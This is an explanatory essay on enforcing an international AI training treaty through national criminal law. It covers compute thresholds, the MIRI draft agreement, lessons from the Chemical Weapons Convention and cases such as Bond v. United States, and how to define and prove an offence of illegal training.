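# Domestic criminal law, individual liability and whistleblower rewards in AI treaty enforcement

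## How a treaty between states comes to bind people and companies

A treaty to limit the development of artificial intelligence (AI) would be an agreement between governments, but private companies do most of the work it would limit. Their engineers write the training code, their executives approve the spending, and cloud providers rent them the chips. To make such a treaty effective, governments therefore need national laws that make a forbidden training run a crime, punish the individuals and firms behind it, and pay and protect insiders who report it. No such treaty is in force, so the evidence on how one might work comes from draft treaties and bills, and from practice in related fields such as chemical weapons and export controls.

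### Why a treaty needs a statute behind it

A treaty creates duties for its States Parties, the countries that have accepted it. When one of them breaks a duty, the others have a complaint against that country, but ordinarily not against the company or engineer whose conduct caused the breach.

The Chemical Weapons Convention, for example, requires States Parties to give up chemical weapons and to stop private parties on their territory from making or using them. But the Convention has no direct force inside American law, so Congress passed a separate Implementation Act, as Justia Verdict's *The Supreme Court Ducks a Treaty Power Question but Raises Broader Questions* (2014) explains. Lawyers call such a treaty "not self-executing" and the national law that carries it out "implementing legislation". Chief Justice John Roberts wrote in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Bond v. United States* that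 the Convention creates obligations only for States Parties and yields no federal law that a court can enforce until Congress legislates.

If a treaty needs legislation to take effect in domestic law, a president cannot give it that effect alone. An earlier case, *Medellín v. Texas*, concerned the duty in the United Nations Charter to comply with decisions of the International Court of Justice. *Bond v. United States and Congress's Role in Implementing Treaties* (2014) recounts that the Court held this duty, too, was not self-executing, and that Congress could make such a decision binding by statute but the president could not do so on his own authority. On that reasoning, a president who brought the United States into an AI treaty could not impose its training limits on companies unless a statute already gave him the power.

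Criminal law is stricter still. The general American rule is that even a self-executing treaty cannot create a federal crime, according to *Self-Executing Treaties, Criminal Law, and Bond v. United States*, a 2013 guest post on the international law blog Opinio Juris. In 1793 the federal government prosecuted a man named Henfield for violating American treaties, but it had no statute to rely on and the prosecution failed.

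In the United Kingdom, a treaty has no effect in the courts until Parliament legislates. In the Netherlands, some treaty clauses take effect directly, but a clause that begins "each Party shall prohibit" still leaves out most of what a criminal court needs: which acts count, what the defendant must have known or intended, and how long the sentence can be. Most legal systems also prohibit punishment for conduct that was not a legal offence at the time. Treaty drafters who want offenders punished therefore usually require States Parties to pass criminal laws, as in Article VII of the Chemical Weapons Convention.

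### From treaty duty to penalty

Suppose a treaty forbids training runs above a certain size (a training run is the computation that produces an AI model or changes it substantially), and a company in one of the States Parties carries one out anyway. The country has promised the other parties that it will prohibit such runs. For that promise to bind the company, the country's legislature must have made such runs a national offence before the company started. If someone then finds credible evidence of the run, a prosecutor can charge the people responsible, or international inspectors can ask to see the site if foreign governments doubt that the country will act. The eventual penalty may be prison, a fine or the loss of a licence.

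The process fails if any step is missing. Prosecutors cannot use even a severe statute against a run that nobody notices, and they cannot get a conviction from an insider's detailed report if the country never made the conduct a crime.

Detection is probably the hardest part to achieve through law alone. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) examines ten ways to detect unauthorised data centres and unauthorised training runs. Five need little or no cooperation from the suspected country: satellite and aerial sensing, energy monitoring, customs data, financial intelligence and whistleblowers. Three depend on access for inspectors, and two on special features in the chips.

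Most of these methods are better at finding buildings than at finding training runs. A satellite can detect the heat of a large computing site, but lawful data centres give off heat too. Wasil and colleagues judge that even inspectors inside the building would probably need chips that keep activity logs to tell a forbidden run from permitted work. An engineer on the project would already know which it was. Wasil and colleagues note that a violator can try to prevent staff from reporting by keeping the organisation small and secretive, or by cutting staff off physically and digitally from the authorities. They suggest regular in-person interviews with employees as a partial answer.

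Sanctions, by contrast, restrict a whole country's trade, assets or travel, and other governments impose them without a court finding any particular person guilty. They suit a government that refuses to comply, but they are too broad a response to one company that breaks the rules in a country trying to follow them. They can also fail to make a government comply. North Korea left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, came under United Nations sanctions after its 2006 nuclear test, and kept building weapons.

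### Compute thresholds

A criminal offence must be defined clearly enough that people can know when they are committing it. AI treaty proposals mostly set the limit by the size of a training run, measured in total floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps a computer performs. A compute threshold is a number of FLOP above which a run needs monitoring or a licence, or is illegal altogether. Wasil and colleagues cite an estimate that the most powerful systems of 2024 took roughly 10^25 FLOP to train.

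*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a detailed draft treaty built on such thresholds, with fifteen articles and commentary. Scher, Abecassis and their two colleagues are members of the Technical Governance Team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation in Berkeley, California. The treaty aims to halt progress towards superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, until developers can build it safely. Scher and colleagues think this could take decades. The United States and China would lead the treaty's coalition and would initially be the only members of its Executive Council. A Coalition Technical Body would run the monitoring.

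The MIRI draft agreement bans new training above 10^24 FLOP and further training of an existing model above 10^23 FLOP. The second limit is aimed at the many large models whose weights are already public. A State Party must report any smaller run of 10^22 FLOP or more in advance, with its code and data, and inspectors from both the United States and China must approve it in writing at the site.

A separate rule requires any cluster of AI chips with more computing capacity than 16 H100s (a widely used NVIDIA chip) to be housed in a facility that the State Party has declared and opened to monitoring. Owners may keep their chips. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule affects almost no hobbyists.

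The hardware rule and the training limits fit together arithmetically. The time a run takes is

T = C / (N × r)

where C is the total FLOP, N the number of chips and r the operations each chip actually performs per second. Scher and colleagues assume 8-bit arithmetic at 50 percent utilisation, which puts r at about 10^15 for an H100. That gives the following times.

| Size of run | 16 H100s | 1,000 H100s | 100,000 H100s |
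|---|---|---|---|
| 10^22 FLOP (monitoring begins) | 7.3 days | 2.8 hours | under 2 minutes |
| 10^23 FLOP (limit for further training) | 73 days | 28 hours | 17 minutes |
| 10^24 FLOP (limit for new training) | 2 years | 11.7 days | 2.8 hours |

A company with 100,000 chips could cross the top threshold in an afternoon, long before any prosecutor had read a complaint. At that scale, the threat of prison can only work by deterring the decision to start, and monitors already in the building would have to stop a run in progress. With 100 hidden chips, the same run takes almost four months, which leaves time for an insider to report it and for the police to arrive. The case for insider reports is strongest for these small clusters, which are also the ones that physical methods are worst at finding. Scher and colleagues expect intelligence services to locate sites of around 10,000 H100s, are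 unsure about sites of 1,000, and think the search may become quite difficult below 100.

The draft uses FLOP as a proxy for what a model can do, which its authors say they would rather limit directly. Nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training, but a developer can estimate the number of operations. The proxy becomes less reliable as algorithms improve. By the estimate the authors use, better algorithms have cut the computation needed for a given level of ability by about a factor of three each year. If that continued, a model that now takes 10^24 FLOP to train would take 10^22, the level at which monitoring starts, in a little over four years. The draft therefore also restricts research into more efficient training and lets the Coalition Technical Body revise the thresholds.

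The top threshold would also affect developers immediately. DeepSeek-V3, an openly released Chinese model, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and by mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above 10^24 FLOP. The law would have to make it a crime for people to repeat work that their employers had recently advertised.

### What the draft asks of national law

The draft explicitly requires penalties for restricted research, but not for exceeding its training limits. Article IV obliges each State Party to "ban and prohibit" training above the limits and not to permit any entity within its jurisdiction to do it, but it does not mention crimes or sentences. Article IX, which is about restricted research, requires each State Party to empower a domestic agency, impose penalties that deter, and pass whatever statutes those penalties need. Read literally, it does not cover an oversized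 training run that uses only well-known methods, or a hidden chip cluster.

A government could thus argue that a licensing system and the power to switch off a data centre satisfied Article IV, even if it created no criminal offence. The paper does seem to assume national legislation, since it cites the American statute that implemented the Chemical Weapons Convention and the changes Congress made to the Clean Air Act after the Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting substances. Still, a negotiator who wanted executives to face prison for illegal training would be wise to write that requirement into the treaty.

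The International Criminal Court offers one route that bypasses national statutes, since it tries individuals directly for a short list of offences, including crimes against humanity. Scher and colleagues suggest in a footnote that States Parties might explore extending that category to researchers who deliberately seek to build superintelligence. This looks unlikely to reach the two countries that matter most, the United States and China, because neither belongs to the Court.

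### A proposal without political backing

The MIRI draft agreement binds nobody. MIRI wrote in 2025 that the political will to adopt it did not exist, and Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026) repeated this in the conference version published that July. MIRI's *Summary* of the draft argues that policies often lack support until there is a crisis or a surge of public concern. MIRI also outlines a gradual approach in which the two powers first renounce certain uses of AI, then open secure channels between officials and disclose their largest systems, and only later negotiate limits on training.

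Some events in 2026 resemble the early steps. In September, Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the two governments would hold regular talks on AI risks and set up a channel for serious incidents, without making clear which incidents would qualify. In November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither step limits the size of a training run. In the same week in November, Trump also rejected global regulation of AI, while Xi called for cooperation on safety (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026).

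### The case for aiming at individuals, and the main doubt

The main argument for applying a treaty to individuals as well as states is that few people are critical to frontier AI development. Scher and colleagues counted 2,708 contributors named in the announcements and technical papers of six leading model families. Allowing for companies that publish no such lists, they estimated that the top AI companies have around 5,000 technical staff. The group critical to frontier development is probably in the hundreds; David Luan, a laboratory head at Amazon, said he would trust fewer than 150 people with a very large computing budget. These counts are rough, but even the some 70,000 people who attend the top AI conferences are few enough for a national agency to keep track of many of them.

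The paper also argues that most researchers want to be law-abiding and gainfully employed. If so, most would obey a ban without any trials. An engineer with a well-paid career and plenty of other offers has a lot to lose from a criminal record, and a company that cannot recruit openly will struggle to assemble a strong team. This seems right for most researchers, but a secret project needs only the few who are willing to break the law. As AI systems took over more of the engineering, it would need fewer people, which would also leave fewer potential witnesses.

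The larger doubt is whether the state will enforce the law. Police, prosecutors and judges work for the government, and a government that runs or tacitly approves of a secret training run can decline to charge anybody. It can also classify the project, so that an engineer who reports it commits a crime. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a country could deliberately undermine the search for chips on its own territory, and their draft provides for foreign inspections, sanctions and, as a last resort, force to deal with violations by states.

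Their ratings of detection methods reflect the same worry: whistleblower programmes are most useful where national criminal law is least likely to be enforced. For clusters of every size, they rate these programmes as somewhat useful to a government searching its own territory in good faith, since it can also use sales records, mandatory reporting and sting operations, and as very useful to foreign governments trying to check on that country.

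## National criminal law under the Chemical Weapons Convention

The Chemical Weapons Convention is probably the best model of a treaty that countries carry out through criminal law. It entered into force in 1997, has 193 member countries, and covers private chemical companies as well as armies. The treaty's agency, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), tracks which members have passed the laws they promised, so there are almost thirty years of results to study.

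### What Article VII requires

*Article VII* of the Chemical Weapons Convention governs national implementation. Under paragraph 1(a), each State Party must prohibit people and companies on its territory, or anywhere else under its jurisdiction, from doing anything that the Convention forbids a state to do, and must enact "penal legislation" to back the prohibition. Article I lists what states must not do, such as develop, produce, stockpile, transfer or use chemical weapons, and paragraph 1(a) applies the whole list to people and companies without a separate list of crimes. Each legislature decides the length of sentences and the mental element, meaning what a defendant must have known, intended or disregarded to be guilty.

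Paragraph 1(b) requires a State Party not to permit forbidden activity in any place under its control, which can include places outside its territory, such as land its army occupies. The State Party must keep the activity from happening, but the paragraph does not mention legislation.

Paragraph 1(c) requires each State Party to extend its criminal law to its nationals abroad. Belgium, for example, must make it a crime for a Belgian chemist to make nerve gas even in a country with no law against it. The paragraph applies only to "natural persons" (human beings), so a State Party has no duty to extend that law to what its companies do in other countries. That omission would matter more in an AI treaty, because a firm can run a training job on rented chips in a country where it has no staff.

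The rest of the article is about cooperation. States Parties must give each other "the appropriate form of legal assistance", which leaves them plenty of room to refuse. Each must name a National Authority as its point of contact with the OPCW and with other members. The OPCW lets each country choose the size and structure of this body. A country with little chemical industry can assign one or two people in an existing ministry, while a country with a lot can set up a separate agency. Each State Party must also inform the OPCW of the laws it has passed, because otherwise nobody could easily tell which countries had legislated.

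Many members did not legislate promptly. In November 1998, some nineteen months after the Convention took effect, the Director-General was still reminding members to implement the treaty in their own law, in OPCW's *Compliance with Article VII* (1998). The agency's lawyers later published sample clauses, as illustrations and not as model text, in OPCW's *National Legislation Implementation Kit for the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2010).

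### Japan before and after the Tokyo attack

Aum Shinrikyo's attacks in Japan show what can go wrong without such a law. The religious cult made the nerve gas sarin at its compound near Mount Fuji. Its members released the gas in the city of Matsumoto in June 1994, killing eight people, and on the Tokyo subway on 20 March 1995, killing more than a dozen and injuring thousands.

Japan had signed the Convention in 1993 but had not yet ratified it, and no Japanese statute made it a crime to manufacture sarin. Killing someone with the gas was murder, but police who found evidence of production before an attack had no chemical weapons offence to charge. They had found sarin residues near the compound months before the subway attack. They held back partly because they were wary of moving against a religious organisation, but the lack of a statute also left them without the most obvious ground for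 acting early.

Japan passed two laws within five weeks of the subway attack. One implemented the Convention by banning chemical weapons and regulating the chemicals used to make them. The other made it a crime to produce, possess or release sarin and similar substances. Japan ratified the Convention that September.

The ordinary law of murder covers the harm only after it has happened. People who want to prevent superintelligence believe nobody would be left to hold a trial, so for them an offence that covers only harmful use of an AI system would be almost worthless.

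### The American and British statutes

The *Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998* implements the Convention in U.S. law. The main offense is in section 229 of title 18 of the U.S. Code, *Prohibited activities*, which makes it a crime to knowingly develop, produce, acquire, transfer, receive, stockpile, keep, own, possess or use a chemical weapon, or to threaten to use one. It is also a crime to help or induce someone else to do any of this, or to attempt or conspire to do it.

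The definition of a chemical weapon does most of the work. Under the 1998 Act, any toxic chemical counts, and so does any ingredient for one, unless the person intends it for a permitted purpose and the type and quantity fit that purpose. The permitted purposes are

- peaceful activity such as industry, farming, research and medicine
- protection against toxic chemicals and chemical weapons
- military uses that do not depend on the chemical's toxicity
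- law enforcement, including riot control and executions.

Guilt depends on purpose, so a water company can lawfully store tonnes of chlorine, while a man who fills one canister with it to gas his neighbour has a chemical weapon. The quantity helps a court decide whether the stated purpose is believable.

The maximum sentence is imprisonment for "any term of years", or death or life imprisonment if someone dies. The Attorney General can also sue for a civil penalty of up to $100,000 per violation, which requires proof only that the violation more likely than not occurred. A convicted defendant must repay what the government spent on seizing and destroying the material. After a hearing, the president can suspend a violator's right to export goods or technology from the United States, even without a criminal conviction. For a large company, losing its exports would probably cost far more than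 a $100,000 penalty.

Section 229 reaches further than Article VII requires. It covers crimes in the United States and crimes by American nationals abroad, but also applies to anyone, anywhere, who attacks an American national abroad or federal property. It also sensibly exempts an otherwise innocent person who tries to seize or destroy a chemical weapon in an emergency.

Much of the Act is about inspections, and it lets a firm that loses trade secrets through an OPCW inspector claim compensation from the United States. Once the firm has made a plausible initial case, the government has to disprove it. If the government is found liable, a foreign inspector responsible for the leak faces American sanctions for at least ten years. An AI statute would need a similar arrangement, because the MIRI draft agreement requires developers to show their training code and data to inspectors from a rival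 power.

The United Kingdom's Chemical Weapons Act 1996 has much the same structure. Section 2 makes it an offence to use, develop, produce, possess or transfer a chemical weapon, or to make military preparations to use one, and the maximum sentence is life imprisonment. Building premises or equipment to produce such weapons is a separate offence with the same maximum. As in the American statute, a chemical intended for a permitted purpose is not a weapon. The Act applies abroad to British nationals and to companies incorporated in the United Kingdom, although Article VII does not require states to cover companies' conduct abroad. A person found with a chemical weapon has a defence if they informed the authorities as soon as they reasonably could after suspecting what it was.

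Less serious offences fall under routine regulation. A business needs a licence to work with the most dangerous listed chemicals, and the usual penalty for working without one is a fine. The Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act* describes the National Authority as a team in a government ministry that handles declarations, inspections and licences. The Act requires the minister to put such a report before Parliament every year. An AI statute could copy this requirement, which takes little effort and keeps a rarely used law from being forgotten.

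### How many countries have passed the laws

In March 2026, the OPCW (2026) counted 131 States Parties, 68 percent of the total, with legislation covering everything it treats as the minimum. That minimum includes definitions, controls on toxic chemicals, prohibitions, penalties, and application to nationals abroad. Another 36 had covered only part of it. The remaining 26 had reported that they had no legislation yet or had not reported at all.

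OPCW's *Overview of the Status of Implementation of Article VII* (2025) has a more detailed breakdown. The table gives the number of States Parties in each group.

| Legislation reported to the OPCW | 2013 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| All minimum measures | 107 | 130 |
| Some minimum measures | 35 | 36 |
| None, or no information | 47 | 27 |
| Full definition of a chemical weapon | 123 | 148 |
| Full coverage of crimes by nationals abroad | 122 | 132 |

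Criminal penalties are more common than complete legislation. By July 2025, 28 years after the Convention took effect, 150 countries had reported full penal sanctions for breaking its basic prohibitions, and 43 had not. The number of countries with complete legislation has grown by about two a year since 2013. At that rate, the 62 countries still without it would need another three decades.

These figures may overstate members' compliance because the OPCW relies on governments' own reports. Of the 27 countries without reported legislation in 2025, only nine answered that year's request for an update. Some governments reported less legislation than they had in earlier years, which the OPCW attributes partly to poor record-keeping. The existence of a law is also weak evidence that the police would use it.

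The reasons for delay are mostly mundane. The OPCW mentions more urgent business, elections that bring in ministers who have never heard of the issue, poor coordination between ministries, high staff turnover and a shortage of people who can draft the law, none of which amounts to opposition to banning chemical weapons. Practical help sometimes works quickly. In July 2025, the OPCW hosted a delegation from the Marshall Islands that included three members of parliament, and the country passed its law that September.

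All 23 States Parties in Eastern Europe have complete legislation, compared with 25 of 52 in Africa. The United States, China, the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea, India, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates also have it. Most of the countries that now have large numbers of AI chips would therefore probably pass the legislation an AI treaty required. The danger is that a developer would move chips to a country that had joined the treaty without making illegal training a crime. Sixteen H100s fit in one room, and a country can host them without an AI industry of its own.

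### *Bond v. United States* and the risk of writing a crime too broadly

A country can also define its treaty crime too broadly. Carol Anne Bond, a microbiologist in Pennsylvania, discovered that her close friend Myrlinda Haynes was pregnant by Bond's husband. Bond took an arsenic-based chemical from her employer, bought another chemical online, and spread them on Haynes's car door, mailbox and front door knob at least 24 times over several months. Haynes usually noticed the powder and avoided it, and her only injury was a minor burn on the thumb.

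Local police did little, but postal inspectors set up cameras and caught Bond. Federal prosecutors charged her under section 229 with possessing and using a chemical weapon. She pleaded guilty, kept her right to appeal, and received a six-year sentence.

Neither chemical is on the lists in the 1998 Act, but the definition does not require that. The U.S. Department of Justice argued before the Supreme Court that section 229 broadly prohibits the knowing use of a chemical weapon, and that Bond's use of toxic chemicals to harm Haynes was not a "peaceful purpose". This reading is hard to fault on the wording, but it is very broad. The Act defines a toxic chemical as anything that can cause death, temporary incapacitation or permanent harm to humans or animals through its chemical action, so under the government's reading a person who poisoned a goldfish with vinegar would have used a chemical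 weapon.

In June 2014 all nine justices agreed to overturn Bond's conviction. Chief Justice Roberts, writing for six of them, held that section 229 did not cover her conduct. American states normally deal with ordinary assaults, and the Court will not assume that Congress meant to take over that work unless the statute makes that clear. Roberts thought the statute left Congress's intention in doubt because it gave a sweeping definition to "chemical weapon", a term that most people associate with warfare. He also pointed out that Article VII lets each country legislate "in accordance with its constitutional processes", so the treaty did not require Congress to disregard the division of power between the federal government and the states.

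The other three justices, Antonin Scalia, Clarence Thomas and Samuel Alito, thought that the statute plainly covered Bond and that applying it to her was unconstitutional. The constitutional question concerned *Missouri v. Holland*, a 1920 decision that allows Congress to pass a law to carry out a valid treaty even where it would otherwise lack the power. The majority avoided that question, so *Holland* remains law, but a cautious drafter would not want an AI statute to depend on it.

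A US law implementing an AI treaty probably would not have to rest on the treaty power. Congress can also regulate interstate and foreign commerce, a power the government chose not to rely on in the lower courts in Bond's case. A company that buys thousands of chips, rents a data centre and trains a model to sell worldwide is clearly engaged in commerce. The main training limit in the MIRI draft agreement would also be hard for an individual like Bond to break. By the arithmetic used for the draft's thresholds, a hobbyist with one H100 would need about 32 years to reach 10^24 FLOP.

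The case still has a practical lesson for drafters. Congress defined the crime by copying the treaty's broad definition, which negotiators had written with states and weapons programmes in mind, and prosecutors then used it in a quarrel between neighbours. A statute on AI training should state its own lower limit and identify the people it is meant for. If Congress wants to cover small local projects, the statute should explicitly include them.

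### Requiring laws from every country

Article VII binds only countries that have joined the Convention, and Egypt, Israel, North Korea and South Sudan have not. The United Nations Security Council partly closed this gap with Resolution 1540, which it adopted unanimously in April 2004. The resolution requires every state to adopt and enforce "appropriate effective laws" that prohibit non-state actors from making, acquiring, possessing, transporting, transferring or using nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. The laws must also cover attempts, accomplices and financing. The Council acted under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which allows it to bind all UN members whether or not they have joined the relevant treaty.

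The Security Council could in principle do the same for AI and order every country to make large unauthorised training runs a crime. The United States and China could not pass such a resolution by themselves, because it needs nine of fifteen votes and no veto from any of the five permanent members. Britain, France and Russia would each have to vote for it or abstain.

It is unclear how much the order would achieve. The 26 Convention members that have reported no implementing legislation have also been bound by Resolution 1540 for over twenty years, so they have left two legal duties unmet, or at least undocumented. The OPCW and the experts who support the Council's 1540 committee run joint workshops on legislation and border controls, which suggests that many governments need help drafting laws more than another obligation. Resolution 1540 also covers only non-state actors, so a similar resolution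 on AI would require governments to police private developers but leave the governments' own secret projects to the treaty.

### Article IX(1) of the MIRI draft agreement

Article IX(1) of the MIRI draft agreement, on restricted research, is the closest equivalent to Article VII of the Convention, but the two differ more than one might expect.

| Subject | Convention, Article VII | MIRI draft, Article IX(1) |
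|---|---|---|
| Conduct covered | Everything the treaty forbids to states | Restricted research only |
| Penalties | Criminal legislation | Penalties that are proportionate and sufficient to deter |
| New statutes | Required where national law falls short | Required where the penalties need them |
| Nationals abroad | Covered, but not companies | Not mentioned |
| Help to other states | Legal assistance | Not mentioned |
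| National body | A point of contact | An agency that monitors, penalises and receives reports |

The agency in the MIRI draft must be much more active than a National Authority needs to be. It must stay in touch with researchers and organisations whose work comes close to the forbidden areas and explain the limits to them. It must also run a secure system for reporting and containing inadvertent discoveries, because a scientist could innocently discover a much more efficient way to train a model. Article VII has no counterpart to this. An implementing statute could go further and protect a scientist who promptly reports such a discovery, much as the British Act protects someone who discovers he has a chemical weapon and tells the police.

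The MIRI draft is weaker on penalties because it lists imposing them among the agency's responsibilities. In most legal systems, an agency can fine a company or take away its licence, but only a court can send someone to prison. A government could therefore read Article IX(1) as a call for administrative fines. Scher and colleagues seem to intend tougher penalties, since they warn in their commentary that penalties may need to be severe and cite the fines and imprisonment in the Atomic Energy Act of 1946. The Convention's phrase "penal legislation" would express this better.

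Oddly, the precedents listed for the draft's Article IX do not include the Convention's Article VII, which is cited only in support of export controls, for a rule on listed chemicals that is actually in Article VI. Borrowing paragraph 1(a) of Article VII would be a simple fix. Each State Party would have to prohibit people and companies from doing anything the agreement forbids to states, and enact penal legislation to enforce this. That one obligation would cover illegal training, hidden chips and banned research. Adding paragraph 1(c), extended to companies, would cover developers who go abroad.

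### Why training runs are harder to define than chemical weapons

The structure of Article VII would transfer to AI fairly easily, but the definition of what is prohibited would not. The Convention uses a list and a purpose test, which work well for chemicals.

Negotiators chose the chemicals in the three Schedules for their toxicity, history of use in warfare and commercial usefulness, according to *Fundamental Provisions* by India's National Authority (NACWC). Schedule 1 contains substances such as sarin and mustard gas, which have almost no civilian use. Schedule 3 contains phosgene and hydrogen cyanide, which have killed soldiers but which industry also uses in large quantities. Governments and inspectors use the Schedules to decide where to look. Guilt under the American Act depends on purpose, so an unlisted chemical can be a weapon and a listed one can be lawful.

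Purpose does little to distinguish permitted AI training from prohibited training. A company building a general-purpose model could truthfully name medicine, programming and education as its goals, and the same model could still be a step towards superintelligence. Comparing the quantity with the purpose does not help either. A chemist who needs a gram of a toxin for research would have to explain why they made ten kilograms, but a developer who uses ten times more computation can answer that it makes a better product.

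AI treaty drafts therefore rely on a numerical limit alone to determine both what inspectors monitor and what is illegal. The website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* carries a related text, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which has the same training limits as the MIRI draft but adds a presumption about purpose. Unauthorised development that exceeds the limits "shall be assumed" to have the aim of creating superintelligence. Between governments, this may be a reasonable way to avoid arguments about motive. In a criminal court, however, a presumption about the defendant's aims that he had no chance to rebut would conflict with the presumption of innocence in many countries. It would be safer to make exceeding the limit the offence and consider motive only at sentencing.

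The same text lets its Executive Council grant exceptions, by a two-thirds vote, for activities such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles. This works like a peaceful-purpose test that officials apply in advance, whereas under the Convention a court decides the question afterwards. Honest developers get more certainty but must wait for permission.

A numerical limit on computation helps prosecutors, who can prove the quantity used from logs, chip counts and electricity bills without showing what the engineers hoped to build. But such a limit goes out of date, and the Convention's record on updating national law is not encouraging. In November 2019 its members agreed to add new families of nerve agents to Schedule 1, and the change took effect for all of them in June 2020. Five years later, only 82 of the 193 States Parties were known to have the change in force in their national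 law. Twelve more had begun the process, and the OPCW had no record of action by the other 99.

AI thresholds would need to change far more often than lists of nerve agents if training methods kept improving. Under the tentative draft, the head of the treaty's agency could change a threshold immediately in an emergency, initially for thirty days. A statute that specified 10^24 FLOP would then be out of date until the legislature amended it. Some countries avoid this problem for chemicals with laws that refer directly to the Convention's current Schedules. An AI statute could refer to the current treaty threshold in the same way, but engineers would need clear notice of changes, since a lawful training run could become a crime within a day.

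The MIRI draft's ban on research starts with neither a numerical threshold nor a list of prohibited work. It restricts improvements to training methods that would "significantly increase" the abilities of general-purpose models or "dramatically reduce" the computation they need. A graduate student with a laptop could plausibly break that rule, so this ban, much more than the training limit, might lead a government to prosecute someone as unlikely as Carol Anne Bond. The draft does assign an international research division to draw up categories and answer researchers' questions, which would help. But it also forbids teaching and publishing banned research, which in the United States raises a free speech question that the courts have never settled. The government sued *The Progressive* magazine in 1979 to stop an article on how the hydrogen bomb works, then dropped the case before the Supreme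 Court could rule.

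## Defining the crime of an illegal training run

A workable offence of illegal training might make a person guilty if, without a licence, they carry out or direct training that brings the total computation used to train a model above the treaty threshold, and they know that it will or consciously ignore a serious risk that it will. No court has tried such an offence, but legislators and judges have argued over most of its elements in other areas of law, including those covering bank deposits and machine guns.

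### What counts as training

Training changes a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output. The first and usually largest stage, in which a language model learns to predict text, clearly counts as training. Later stages are less clear. In reinforcement learning, the model produces many trial answers, and the developer adjusts its parameters to make answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. Producing the answers can take more computation than adjusting the parameters, and a defence lawyer would argue that producing them is just ordinary use of a finished model.

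Two existing laws already define which computation counts toward a training run's total. The European Union's AI Act counts all computation meant to improve a model before release, including the generation of synthetic training data. California's 2025 law on frontier AI counts the original run plus later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other modifications. Both laws use the total only to decide which developers have extra duties, and neither makes a large run a crime, but a criminal statute could borrow their definitions.

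### Proving the number of operations

A prosecutor can estimate the size of a run from the model or from the chips. The first method uses a standard approximation:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

where C is the total FLOP, P the number of parameters the model uses for each token (a word or part of a word) and D the number of tokens in training. The 6 comes from roughly two operations per parameter to process a token and four to learn from it. DeepSeek-V3 uses 37 billion parameters per token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

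The second method multiplies the number of chips by their running time and speed. DeepSeek reported about 2.66 million chip-hours for the same stage of training, on a version of the H100 sold in China. At the speed assumed in the MIRI draft agreement, about 10^15 operations per second per chip, that comes to 9.6 × 10^24 FLOP. This is almost three times too high because the chips did less useful work per second than assumed.

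An estimate with that much error is good enough for an inspector choosing which building to visit, but not for a jury deciding whether to convict. Suppose the police seize a cluster whose electricity records imply a run of 2 × 10^24 FLOP. If the chips worked as inefficiently as DeepSeek's, the true figure was about 7 × 10^23, which is legal under the draft's limit for new models. Prosecutors would therefore want the training logs or the model itself, and a developer who expects a raid will try to destroy both.

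A legislature could avoid the problem by defining the offence in terms of capacity, meaning the chips' rated speed multiplied by the hours they ran. Prosecutors could then nearly prove the case from purchase records and power bills. But some developers with inefficient code would be guilty even though the computation they actually performed stayed below the limit. That seems tolerable if anyone near the limit can apply for a licence, and much less so otherwise.

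### Why linked runs have to count together

A cluster of 16 H100s reaches the monitoring threshold in 7.3 days and the limit for new models in about two years. A developer with such a cluster could stop training every seven days, save the model and resume the next morning. If the law treated each week as a separate run, none of the runs would be reportable, yet after two years the saved model would have received as much training as a banned one. With 1,000 chips, the developer could do this in under two weeks by restarting about every two and a half hours.

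The compute count for a model therefore has to include every run that contributed to its parameters, regardless of who carried out each run or how much time passed between runs. The MIRI draft's separate limit of 10^23 FLOP for further training of an existing model also has to apply to the combined total, or a developer could evade it by splitting the training into ten sessions of 10^22 FLOP.

Developers can split up hardware too. The draft allows a cluster of 16 H100s to stay outside declared facilities, so a hundred such clusters in separate locations would contain 1,600 chips. Training one model together over the internet, they could in theory reach 10^24 FLOP in 7.3 days. Slow connections would mean the run took longer, perhaps much longer, but the statute should still treat chips that train the same model as one cluster, wherever they are.

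It is harder to say how far the link extends. Developers often use distillation, which means training a small model on a larger one's answers. If the statute added the large model's entire training total to the small one's, a student who fine-tuned a tiny model on answers from a public chatbot would commit a serious crime. If it added nothing, a company could transfer much of an illegal model's ability to a small model without adding to the small model's legal total. A reasonable middle position is to count the computation that produced the answers, as the European rules do, though this understates what the small model gains. A separate ban on using the output of a model known to be illegal would cover most of what this count misses.

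American banking law shows how to deal with people who deliberately split up an activity to stay under a legal threshold. Banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, and it is a crime to break up a transaction to avoid the report. Waldemar Ratzlaf, who owed a Nevada casino $160,000, went from bank to bank buying cheques for just under the limit. In 1994 the Supreme Court overturned his conviction because prosecutors had not proved that he knew the splitting was illegal. Congress removed that requirement the same year.

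An AI statute could use both halves of this approach. A rule that adds up linked runs would catch a developer who exceeds the limit in small steps. An offence of splitting runs to avoid monitoring would catch a developer who stops before exceeding it, and would let the police act while the total was still fairly small.

### What each participant must have known

The most important choice in defining the offence is probably how much a defendant must have known about the size of the run. In *Staples v. United States* (1994), the police found a rifle that someone had modified to fire automatically, which made it an unregistered machine gun. Its owner, Harold Staples, said it had never fired automatically for him. The Supreme Court held that the government had to prove he knew about the feature that brought the rifle under the statute, because many Americans innocently own ordinary rifles.

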